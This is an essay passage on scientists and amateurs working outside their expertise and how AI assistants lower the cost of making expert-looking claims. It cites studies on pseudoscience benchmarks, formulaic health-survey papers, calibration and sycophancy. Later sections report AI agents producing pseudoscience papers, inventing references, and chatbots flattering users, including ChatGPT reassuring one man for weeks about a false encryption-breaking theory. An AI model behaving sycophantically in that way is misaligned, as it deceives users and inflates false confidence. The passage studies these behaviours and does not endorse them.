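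Collins and Pinch are more sympathetic to Pauling. They think the case illustrates what they call the experimenters' regress. We can't tell whether a trial was competent without knowing the right answer, and we can't know the right answer without a competent trial. They conclude that nobody ever conclusively refuted the claim that vitamin C can control cancer. They are right that a determined critic can always find a difference between two studies. But anyone can see the flaw in Cameron's starting dates without first knowing whether vitamin C works, so the regress doesn't make his comparison as reliable as a randomised trial.

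The Mayo patients only swallowed vitamin C, while most of Cameron's had also received it intravenously. This important difference got little attention at the time. Justin Stebbing, a biomedical scientist, explains in The New Daily's *Vitamin C and cancer* (2026) that the gut absorbs only a limited amount, while a drip can raise blood levels tens or hundreds of times higher than tablets can. At those levels the vitamin can damage cancer cells in the laboratory. Small trials in patients have given mixed results, with some reports of less pain and fatigue. No large trial has yet shown that the treatment prolongs life.

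Stebbing credits Pauling with sensing that a drip would work differently. Pauling's reply to Lewis suggests otherwise, since he treated the total amount of vitamin C as the only thing that had varied. If intravenous vitamin C turns out to help, Pauling will be close to what Ballantyne means by a trespasser who is right by luck.

### What it cost to answer him

Fourteen years passed between Cameron's first letter and the second Mayo trial. The two Mayo trials enrolled 250 seriously ill people, and the Sloan-Kettering cancer institute had already treated 23 others without a clear response. Between 1972 and 1979, researchers published 29 placebo-controlled studies of vitamin C and colds, with 8,409 participants. Pauling's book prompted much of this work, and few other chemists could have led so many doctors to study a question. Some of it was useful, because it established that vitamin C has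 a small effect on how long colds last.

Pauling's claims about vitamin C also put patients at risk. Cameron cites a CBS estimate that 100,000 Americans with cancer were taking it. Many presumably took it alongside standard treatment, with little harm to most of them, but others may have refused treatment that could have helped. Pauling's wife, Ava, declined radiotherapy and chemotherapy after surgery for stomach cancer and reportedly took ten grams of vitamin C a day. She lived for five years, and her husband became more determined to continue. Her survival was weak evidence that the vitamin worked, since about 13% of such patients lived that long anyway.

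### Seitz and Montagnier

Pauling made claims that a trial could test, whereas the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, mostly argued that other people's evidence was too weak. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell his story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). From the late 1970s he advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds on its funding of medical research. He later chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that disputed the evidence for global warming. In 1998 he wrote a covering letter for a petition against the Kyoto Protocol, the international treaty on greenhouse gases. The organisers enclosed an article formatted like a paper from the Academy's journal, and the Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

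Seitz did no climate research of his own, so his critics had no experiment to repeat and could only defend a large body of work piece by piece. His past offices and the institute won him an audience that his knowledge of the subject would not have.

The virologist Luc Montagnier shared a Nobel Prize in 2008 for discovering HIV. The next year he reported that DNA from bacteria gave off electromagnetic signals even in extremely dilute solutions, a claim about physics as much as biology. He chaired the editorial board of the journal that published the paper, which accepted it within days. Most people who write outside their field have no such way around reviewers. In 2020 he also claimed that someone had inserted pieces of HIV into the new coronavirus, and other virologists replied that many viruses share those short sequences. That mistake was much closer to his own field, so working outside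 one's expertise can't explain all the errors famous scientists make late in their careers.

### Outsiders who were right

The physicist Luis Alvarez also had a Nobel Prize when he took up the extinction of the dinosaurs. His son Walter, a geologist, had collected clay near Gubbio in Italy from a thin layer that formed at the time of the extinction. To find out how long the layer had taken to settle, Luis suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives steadily in dust from space. The nuclear chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel found about thirty times as much iridium in the clay as in the surrounding rock, far more than the dust could have supplied.

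The team first considered an exploding star, which should also have left a particular form of plutonium. Asaro and Michel seemed to find it, but found none when they repeated the measurement with a fresh sample. The team gave up the idea and in 1980 proposed that a large asteroid had hit the Earth. Geologists later identified a crater of the right age in Mexico.

Alvarez's team shows how collaboration can help scientists work outside their own fields, because its members had the skills to catch one another's errors. But it included no palaeontologist, and many palaeontologists resisted its impact theory for years. Alvarez told the *New York Times* in 1988 that they were more like stamp collectors than good scientists. He had help with the geology and was right about the impact, but he still dismissed a field that held some of the relevant evidence.

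Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, fossils and rocks on either side of the Atlantic, and to signs that some regions once had very different climates. He was an expert on climate but had to rely on other people's research for much of the other evidence. Most geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s, when evidence from the sea floor persuaded them.

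Wegener's critics had good reasons to reject his explanation of continental drift, although people often cite his case as proof that experts are closed-minded. He suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, and physicists correctly replied that these forces were far too weak. He also thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, when the true figure is a few centimetres. But his critics were wrong to conclude from the flaws in his mechanism that the continents had stayed where they were.

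Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, opened *What Is Life?* (1944) with an apology for writing about biology. He wrote that scientists should normally keep to subjects they have mastered, but that no one could any longer master more than a small part of science, so some people had to try to combine its results and risk looking foolish. He suggested that genes are molecules whose irregular structure carries a code, and both James Watson and Francis Crick said that the book had influenced them. The biologist Max Perutz later judged that what was true in the book was not original, and that most of what was original was known to be false when Schrödinger wrote it. Schrödinger succeeded largely by directing other people to a good question, which an outsider can do without having the right answer.

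### How often outsiders succeed

We can't estimate from these stories how often outsiders are right. Wegener is famous because the continents do move, and hardly anyone remembers the amateur theories of geology that failed.

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its authors had cited before. An identical mix counted as no move, and no overlap counted as the largest possible move. About 7% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away. The researchers call this drop the pivot penalty.

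The penalty appeared across fields and career stages, and in collaborative work too. It also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew scientists into new areas, which makes it less likely that the cause is simply weaker researchers moving more often. The penalty fits Ballantyne and Dunning's view that skills transfer less well the further people move from their own field.

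Citations are an imperfect measure of whether a paper is right, because a newcomer may do good work that nobody in the field notices. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft also questioned the use of journals as a stand-in for fields and thought the authors had not looked hard enough for the benefits of moving between fields.

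*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of PhD admissions, suggests that both reputation and preparation matter. Applicants who wanted to change discipline were at a disadvantage even this early in their careers. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. Such a letter may reassure a committee, or it may go to applicants who are better prepared. Students who enrolled in a new discipline were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders fail more often but make up for it with rare, brilliant successes.

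Other research has found that outsiders can have an advantage. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani, in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online with a prize for a solution. More than 12,000 scientists took part. The further a problem was from a solver's field, the more likely that solver was to win.

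Philip Tetlock found that specialists had little advantage in political forecasting. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Overall, they did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance. They were hardly more accurate about their own speciality than about other subjects, though they beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing.

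These findings are compatible because the tasks were different. The companies had mostly posted problems that their own specialists couldn't solve, so the field's usual methods had probably failed already and a fresh approach was more useful. Solvers chose which problems to attempt, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. A company could discard a bad answer after spending a little time on it. In ordinary research, newcomers work on questions where the usual methods often succeed, and they have to learn those methods first.

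Specialised knowledge was of little use on the questions Tetlock put to experts, so they forecast almost as well outside their speciality as within it. His result is a reason to distrust confident forecasts from anyone, including outsiders. It has little bearing on questions such as whether a drug works, which specialists have reliable methods for answering.

An outsider's chances therefore seem best when insiders are stuck and the answer is easy to test. Mathematics is an obvious candidate for outsiders with AI assistants, because software can check a formal proof. Cameron and Pauling's claim, by contrast, took years and hundreds of patients to test.

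### What used to slow trespassers down

Cameron and Pauling took five years to get from their first letters to the 1976 paper. Meuli had to search ten years of hospital records by hand, and twenty years' worth for one rare tumour. With access to those records, an AI assistant could probably find matching patients and run the statistics in an afternoon, then draft the paper, though it could not have treated anyone. AI saves the most time on claims that need no new data, such as a reanalysis of four published trials or a new theory of dark matter.

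Scientists who worked outside their fields also needed collaborators. Pauling relied on Cameron for patients, and Alvarez relied on Asaro and Michel to measure the iridium. A co-author can refuse to sign a paper or insist on repeating a measurement. With AI, someone whose paper requires only analysis and prose can now finish it without consulting anyone who might object.

Journals were another obstacle, even for Pauling. The *Lancet* rejected Cameron's first results. The National Academy's journal turned down his first joint paper with Pauling, although its rules entitled Pauling, as a member, to publish there. Cameron sent a later study to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1984 and was still waiting for a decision in January 1986. Editors still decide what their journals publish, but AI assistants make it much easier to rewrite a rejected paper for another journal, and a preprint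 server may accept it with only light screening.

Fame helped Pauling past obstacles that would have stopped most people. After the Academy's journal refused the joint paper, the editor of *Oncology* agreed to publish it without seeing it. When the first Mayo trial went against him, President Carter and allies in Congress supported his request for a second. An AI assistant can't give a retired shopkeeper that kind of influence, and his paper on vitamin C would probably persuade few doctors. But an editor would still have to read enough of it to reject it, and do the same for every other unknown author's paper.

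## How much AI lowers the cost of making a claim

To make an expert-looking claim in a new field, a person has to learn the vocabulary, find the earlier research, analyse data, write a paper in the form the field expects, and answer objections. AI assistants reduce the work in every step, though more in some than in others, and they leave part of each step to the user.

### Five steps

A retired accountant who suspects that low vitamin D causes depression may not know what an odds ratio is or how epidemiologists measure depression, but an assistant can explain both in a few minutes. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, describe language models as expert summarisers that quickly give a researcher a working understanding of another field. They worry that this will replace collaboration with people who know the field,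 and call the result "epistemic trespassing". The accountant can soon use the terms correctly, but she may not think to ask whether a short questionnaire is a good measure of depression.

An assistant can also find and summarise dozens of papers in the time she would need to read one, but some of its references may not exist. In *PseudoBench* (2026), a test of seven AI research agents, between 4% and 18% of the outside references in the agents' papers looked invented. She can catch an invented reference by looking it up, which takes no expertise. She would find it much harder to notice that an important paper is missing, or that specialists no longer trust one she cites.

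An assistant can write the code to download a public health survey, fit a regression and draw the charts. The accountant still has to decide what else to adjust for, or accept the assistant's choice without being able to judge it. Maupin and colleagues found three papers that used the same large US survey to link low vitamin D to depression. Another study of that survey found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and food security (reliable access to enough food). The three simpler papers received 30 citations in total, and the more careful one received 2.

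AI has made writing much easier for nearly everyone. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had such signs by the end of 2025. Researchers who use AI still have to make sure that the methods section describes what happened.

An AI assistant can draft a reply to every objection a reviewer raises. The *Journal of Global Health* asks authors who use open data to explain five aspects of their analysis, but *Beyond “Epidemiological Alchemy” in the Era of Open Data and Generative AI* points out that AI can produce these explanations mechanically too. The accountant still has to decide whether the reviewer is right. If she can't tell, she may send a fluent rebuttal when she should have withdrawn the paper.

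Checking an assistant's work also takes time. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey of scientists who said AI saved them time, 46% of whom spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. An expert checks because she can see what might be wrong, but the accountant may skip most of the checking, partly because she wouldn't know where to look. AI may therefore save the most effort for the people least able to judge the result.

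### Two hundred absurd claims

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a project from plan to finished paper with little human help. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities built *PseudoBench* to test whether such agents will write up pseudoscience.

The researchers wanted claims that are "not even wrong", because they can't be tested or because they contradict well-established science. Calling light "God's ruse" qualifies, whereas giving its speed as 299,792 metres per second is merely wrong. They collected 8,484 items from Wikipedia entries on pseudoscience and from a Chinese online forum for fringe theories. After removing duplicates and anything open to serious debate, they chose 200 of the most absurd claims and wrote a few sentences of supposed evidence for each. One task was to invent a perpetual motion machine.

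Seven agents received each claim. Codex, Claude Code, OpenClaw and Nanobot are general-purpose agents, while EvoScientist, ResearchClaw and ARIS are specialised for research. Claude Code ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other six on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agents had to plan a study, write any code it needed, produce figures or other results, and deliver a complete paper as a PDF.

The fastest agent averaged 210 seconds per paper and the slowest 835, or about 3.5 and 14 minutes. Five of the seven agents never refused a task outright, and the other two refused 3% and 4% of the tasks. Sometimes an agent wrote a paper that abandoned or contradicted the claim, which the researchers call an implicit refusal. Implicit refusal rates ranged from 1.5% to 13.4%.

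GPT-5.4 was also the main judge. It graded every paper from 1 to 5 on 14 criteria in three groups: the quality of the report, how closely it kept to the claim and its evidence, and how persuasive it would be to a non-expert. The researchers converted each group's average to a scale from 0 to 100. The hazard score is the mean of the three, and resistance is 100 minus hazard. OpenClaw, for example, scored 84.8 for quality, 70.9 for keeping to the claim and 62.0 for persuasiveness, so its hazard was 72.6 and its resistance 27.4. No agent had a higher resistance, and Claude Code had the lowest, at 15.4.

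The refusal rates are a better guide than these resistance scores to how often an agent declined to go along with a claim. OpenClaw's score of 27.4% does not mean that it resisted 27.4% of the claims. Good presentation also lowers the score, so an agent that wrote a perfectly presented refutation, with 100 for quality and 0 for the rest, would get a resistance score of only 67.

The agents resisted a claim less when it resembled real science. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well a paper preserved the original claim, papers on physics, engineering and earth science averaged about 86, and those on mathematics and mysticism about 74. The researchers suggest that mathematical claims scored lower because an agent can check them by calculation, and mystical claims because they don't sound like science. A false claim about physics gives an agent formulas and models to build on, and often can't be refuted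 quickly. This matters for trespassing because a trespasser's theory is more likely to resemble real physics than mysticism.

However, the agents had been instructed to favour methods and material that supported the claim, and not to soften it or turn the task into a fact-check. When the researchers dropped these instructions and reran Codex on all 200 claims, implicit refusals rose from 7% to 48.5% and persuasiveness fell from 74 to about 20, while the quality of the papers hardly changed. The researchers count the remaining 51.5% as supporting pseudoscience. That is probably too many, because a paper counted as an implicit refusal only if it got the lowest possible grade for preserving the claim, and some of the others may have weakened it. Real users' requests probably fall between the two prompts, because people who believe their own theory will ask for help proving it, but few will tell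 the agent not to check the facts.

The choice of judge is a smaller problem, although GPT-5.4 was mostly grading papers it had written. A human annotator who graded 100 of the Codex papers gave them an average hazard score of 79.3, against 76.3 from the model, and the two agreed closely on individual criteria. But nobody tested whether the papers persuaded real readers, and an editor could reject a paper on perpetual motion after reading the title. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently. *PseudoBench* is good evidence that a complete, paper-like document now takes only a few minutes of computer time to produce, but much weaker evidence about what happens to the document afterwards.

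### Papers mined from health surveys

Journals have published many papers that took little work to produce but make plausible claims. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle and releases the data for anyone to use. Its 2021–2023 release has more than 700 variables. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition, such as blood cadmium to depression. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

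A researcher can produce a paper of this kind without a laboratory or patients, using free software packages to fetch the data and a standard regression to analyze it. They can then repeat the analysis with another factor. Someone who tested 700 factors unrelated to depression would expect about 35 to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and could write a paper on each.

Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked some factor to depression without correcting for multiple testing. When they applied a standard correction across all 28 results, only 13 remained statistically significant, though they accept that the right number of tests to correct for is debatable. Some papers had also used only part of the available data without explaining why. Two tested the same inflammation index against diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although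 NHANES had suitable data from 1999 to 2020.

Other papers repeated one another. Maupin and colleagues counted 411 NHANES papers, published between 2021 and July 2025, that tested the same factor against the same condition as at least one other paper. Of these, 12 appeared in 2022 and 198 in 2024. To see how easily AI could produce such a paper, they had language models rewrite three published ones with altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, plus roughly two more to correct mistakes, and none would have triggered a warning from a leading plagiarism checker. An honest researcher working outside their field wouldn't invent numbers, but a real analysis of the same data need not take much longer.

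It is harder to say how much of the surge AI caused. The number of single-factor papers had already risen from about four a year to 33 before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so ChatGPT can't explain that rise. The much larger increases since then fit the timing better. The wording of the papers can't show how much AI contributed, because most other biomedical papers now show signs of AI too.

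Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, used the trend from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers each of 36 health datasets would produce. Nine datasets exceeded the forecast range, and together they accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about twice as many as expected. The increases came at different times, whereas they might have come all at once if AI were the only cause. Papers using NHANES broke with the trend in 2023, those using the US database of drug side effects did so in 2024, and papers using two other datasets accelerated most in 2025. Spick and colleagues suggest that people discovered the datasets at different times. AI probably made it easier to follow an existing formula for writing papers, which then spread from one dataset to the next. Some of the growth may also be legitimate, since UK Biobank,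 one of the nine, has released new data over the years.

The surge in duplicates is better evidence that claims have become easier to make than that more people are making them outside their expertise. Maupin and colleagues say they can't distinguish researchers who strayed outside their expertise from paper mills, and they think paper mills are the only plausible explanation for the overall surge.

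### When a weak paper is worth sending

A simple model shows why papers that take little effort to write could create a lot of work for the people who check them. The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a person submits a paper when the chance of acceptance times the benefit is greater than the cost. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) uses the same rule for authors deciding whether to try a prestigious journal, but it assumes the paper already exists and counts only the cost of submitting it.

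Suppose an author values a publication at 100 hours of work. A paper that takes 50 hours is then worth writing only if its chance of acceptance is above 50%. If AI cuts the work to 2 hours, any chance above 2% is enough. A checker still spends 5 hours on each paper.

| | Paper takes 50 hours | Paper takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance worth gambling on | 50% | 2% |
| Papers sent per acceptance, at that chance | 2 | 50 |
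| Authors' hours per acceptance | 100 | 100 |
| Checkers' hours per acceptance | 10 | 250 |

The weakest authors who still submit spend 100 hours per success in both cases, but the checkers' work rises from 10 hours to 250. When papers took a lot of work to write, people with poor ones mostly didn't submit them, so the checkers had much less sorting to do.

The total time spent checking depends on how many weak papers people have to send. For example, 100 people might have papers with a 60% chance of acceptance, and 900 might have papers with a 5% chance. If a paper takes 50 hours to produce, only the first group submits, and checkers spend 500 hours, or five per paper, to accept 60. If it takes 2 hours, everyone submits, and checkers need 5,000 hours to accept 105. If they still have only 500 hours and pick papers at random, they will read 100 and accept about ten.

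Overloaded reviewers may also become less accurate. Bergstrom and Gross describe a loop in which worse reviewing gives weak papers a better chance, so more authors risk submitting them and reviewers' load grows again. They doubt that the loop would continue until everyone submits everything. The five hours could also rise. One editor quoted in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) said that AI-improved presentation had made papers harder to reject at first screening, so more of them went on to associate editors.

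Authors decide whether to write a paper based on their own belief about its chance of success. Amateurs who are certain they can trisect any angle would have written their papers whether each took 50 hours or 500, so AI mainly changes how many they send. In Kuhle's model (*AI-Augmented Research*, 2026), the number of papers an author writes is inversely proportional to the cost of writing, so a cost 25 times lower means 25 times as many papers.

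Actual output has grown far less than that. Achim cites an estimate that scientists who adopted language models produced between 24% and 89% more manuscripts. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. Papers with heavily AI-generated text accounted for nearly all of the increase, and the journal rejected most of them. Much research still needs experiments or fieldwork, so a fall from 50 hours to 2 is more realistic for something like another NHANES paper.

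### Sound work gets cheaper too

One objection is that the time a paper used to take kept out good papers as well as bad ones. In the model, someone with a 40% chance of acceptance stays away when a paper takes 50 hours. The time needed was also unfair to some researchers. Someone who needs 80 hours because she is writing in a second language would have to be 80% sure of acceptance, while a native speaker with the same results could submit at 50%. An assistant that removes this difference removes a barrier unrelated to the quality of the research. The title of one study gives the objection some support: *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025). Suchak and colleagues thought that many of the links reported even in the formulaic NHANES papers were still of scientific interest.

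To show whether the net effect is good, the model would have to include how many of the extra papers are sound. If the 900 newcomers had a 40% chance of acceptance instead of 5%, each additional acceptance would take checkers 12.5 hours rather than 100. But acceptance is only a proxy for soundness, so the model would also have to include how often checkers accept false claims and reject true ones, and how much harm a published false claim does compared with the good of a true one. Nobody has reliable figures for all of these, least of all for people writing outside their own fields.

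Achim's model suggests that the effect of cheaper research production depends on whether editors can observe a paper's quality directly. If they can, cheaper production never reduces the amount of knowledge that reviewers verify, and may increase it. If they have to infer quality from features that are costly to produce, such as a project's scope, cheaper production eventually stops increasing verified knowledge and can reduce it, even when editors make the best possible decisions. Achim adds that society might still benefit overall, because research would cost less.

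AI can also make checking easier. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models journals and finds that junk submissions lengthen delays, which drives genuine authors away, while AI that adds to a journal's reviewing capacity has the opposite effect. In Kuhle's analysis, readers who are short of time ignore authors with poor reputations, trust those with good ones, and check only the authors in between. As writing gets easier, that middle group shrinks, so readers ignore unknown authors and trust famous ones without checking. Kuhle finds that AI helps unknown authors get read only if the time needed to check a paper falls by a larger proportion than the effort of writing one.

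With the numbers used here, AI cuts writing time to a twenty-fifth, so the checker's five hours would have to fall to less than 12 minutes for checking to speed up more than writing. Software might check a formally written proof that quickly. But a reviewer of the accountant's paper on vitamin D would still have to notice that she had not asked whether her depressed subjects had enough to eat.

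## Does AI assistance make people surer than they should be?

When well-calibrated people say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. Calibration requires metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for example by noticing that one has followed each line of a proof without seeing why it works. To find out whether an assistant harms calibration, researchers need to measure confidence and accuracy both with and without it, and few have done so.

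### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on logic, grammar and humour, and asked them how they thought they had done compared with everyone else. Students in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 points too high according to *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need much the same skills to do a task well as to see that they have done it badly. For example, a student who can't tell a valid argument from an invalid one will make bad arguments and think they are good.

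This is why Ballantyne expects many trespassers not to notice that they are trespassing. Pauling would have needed some experience of clinical research to see why the starting date mattered so much in Cameron's comparison. Trespassers also bring confidence that they may have earned in their own field.

Critics, including the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski, argue that the Dunning–Kruger effect may be largely a statistical artefact. Suppose every student guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, then overrate themselves by 53 points, while the top quarter, who average about the 88th, underrate themselves by 23. This looks like the effect, even though the weak students know no less about their own ability than the strong ones. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because the bottom quarter includes people who did worse than usual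 but guessed according to their usual performance. However, when Jansen and colleagues gave 3,543 people a logic test in 2021, they still found the effect using a statistical model designed to allow for such problems.

Multiple-choice tests also make weak students seem worse than they are at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. These students guess more often, and a lucky guess is a correct answer in which they have little confidence. Matti Vuorre and Janet Metcalfe found that better performers were better at making this distinction on multiple-choice tests, but not when people had to supply their own answers.

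Ballantyne's prediction still stands even if the critics are right. If people's estimates of their ability have little to do with their actual ability, as the critics argue, a trespasser learns very little from feeling competent.

### Guessing one's own score

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants had a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o beside the questions and had to use it at least once for each. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

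Participants who used AI scored 12.98 on average, compared with 9.45 for Jansen's participants, who answered the same questions without it. But the AI users thought they had scored 16.50 on average. The researchers report a three-point gain and a four-point overestimate, though both differences are about 3.5 points.

People also overrate themselves on this test without AI, so the researchers' second experiment, which had its own control group, is more informative. They analysed the results of 452 people, all of whom they had promised extra pay for accurate guesses.

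| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average guess | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

In one study, ChatGPT raised people's guesses of their own scores by about as much as it raised the scores, so they overrated themselves no more with it than without it. HIIT, a Finnish research institute, gave a different impression by titling its news item about the study *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

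People who used ChatGPT made fewer mistakes than the control group but rated themselves more confident in the ones they made, and they were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong. Someone writing outside their expertise might be less likely to recheck such a mistake before publishing it.

With AI, weak performers still overrated themselves more than strong performers did, but the gap was smaller. In the first experiment, the weakest group overrated themselves by 4.5 points and the strongest by 1.7. Fernandes and colleagues base their claim that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared on a statistical model. In that model, the effect requires both a bias that makes everyone guess too high and noise that weakens the connection between people's guesses and their skill. A noise parameter of 1 means the connection is not weakened. The parameter was 1.01 for people using ChatGPT, compared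 with 1.78 for Jansen's participants. The difference was less clear-cut in the second experiment, where it was 1.13 with AI and 1.53 without.

The flattening may have occurred because most people scored around 14, which left less difference in performance for them to overlook. Their scores were this close because ChatGPT averaged 13.65 on its own and 59% of the participants in the first experiment relied heavily on it, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

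### Output without competence

Novices can usually tell something about their competence from their own work, because their inexperience tends to show in it. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, argues that AI weakens this connection because it improves what people produce much more than what they understand. If people judge themselves by the product, their confidence rises with its quality and becomes less tied to their ability. Koch calls this metacognitive decoupling and thinks it fits the evidence better than the popular idea that AI strengthens the Dunning–Kruger effect.

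Koch's evidence comes from other researchers' studies, each of which supports one part of his model, and his graphs of confidence against competence are sketches. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with almost a thousand students, those who practised mathematics with an unrestricted assistant did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Steyvers and his colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell which answers were right. In a third experiment, people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and the effect lasted after the system was no longer in use.

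The law school test gives less support to the idea that people mistake an assistant's ability for their own. Fernandes and colleagues asked the ChatGPT users how many questions they had solved *using the AI*, so a high guess could reflect too much faith in ChatGPT. They also asked how many questions they would have solved without it. Participants in the first experiment said 11.64 before the test and 11.61 after it. That was probably still too high, but getting help on 20 questions had not raised their opinion of their unaided ability. The second experiment also counts against Koch's claim that calibration tends to stagnate or get worse as output improves, at least if worse calibration means a wider gap between guess and score.

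A month spent developing a theory could affect people differently from an hour of logic puzzles. Koch expects people to stay better calibrated if they have expertise in the subject or get feedback from someone else. Someone working outside their field, alone with an assistant, has neither.

### Assistants that agree

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so this training encourages sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how sycophancy could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

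Their ideal reasoner has some initial evidence, d₀, picks a hypothesis, h\*, and describes it to a chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new piece of evidence, d₁, and the reasoner updates by Bayes's rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

This works if d₁ is a fair sample of the world. A sycophantic chatbot instead chooses examples that h\* would predict, all of which can be true. The reasoner, who doesn't know this, counts each one as independent support and grows surer of h\*. Batista and Griffiths show that across many such reasoners, the share who back the right hypothesis stays the same on average. If 10% start with the right hypothesis, about 10% will have it after a hundred rounds, but by then nearly all the reasoners will be close to certain.

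Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. They showed participants the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three are even. Many people first guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their current guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another example.

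When the chatbot gave random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule, and average confidence fell by 57 points on a 100-point scale as their first guesses failed. With an ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about choosing examples, only 5.9% found it and confidence rose by 5.4 points. A chatbot that the researchers had told to confirm people's guesses produced similar results, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

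The rise in confidence with the ordinary chatbot was small, and no group worked without a chatbot. Wason had found that people on their own mostly test examples that fit their theory, so the ordinary chatbot may have left this habit uncorrected rather than made it worse. Participants also had little at stake in the answer, and the researchers caution that people may respond differently when they discuss beliefs they care about.

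The same thing could easily happen in research. If the accountant asks for studies that link low vitamin D to depression, an assistant could give her three simple papers and leave out the one that adjusted for diet. Because all three papers exist, checking for invented references wouldn't reveal the omission.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied more strongly held beliefs in three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics such as gun control. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect, though reportedly not when compared with a control group. The flattering chatbots' one-sided choice of facts accounted for the extra certainty, while their validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If that is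 right, removing the compliments could leave much of the overconfidence in place.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to a model designed not to take their side. The second model may have caused some of that difference by making people doubt themselves. People also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its replies higher in quality, so they probably wouldn't choose to switch to a more critical one. The version published in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports the same pattern.

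The experiments on gun control and family quarrels are good evidence that agreement makes people surer. They can't measure how far the extra certainty exceeds what the evidence justifies, because there is no correct answer to check against. The number puzzle has a right answer and so allows that measurement, but hardly anyone cares about it.

### Breakthroughs that weren't

*The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, had spent about 300 hours over three weeks that May talking to ChatGPT. He began by asking about the number pi. ChatGPT called his remarks insightful, and the conversation grew into a new mathematical theory that ChatGPT said could break the encryption protecting much of the internet. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He wrote to security experts and government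 agencies, but hardly anyone replied. He gave up the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

Brooks kept asking whether he was wrong, unlike the oblivious trespasser Ballantyne expects. But he asked the assistant that had helped him build the theory, in a conversation that already contained weeks of agreement. Gemini started without that history. When the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

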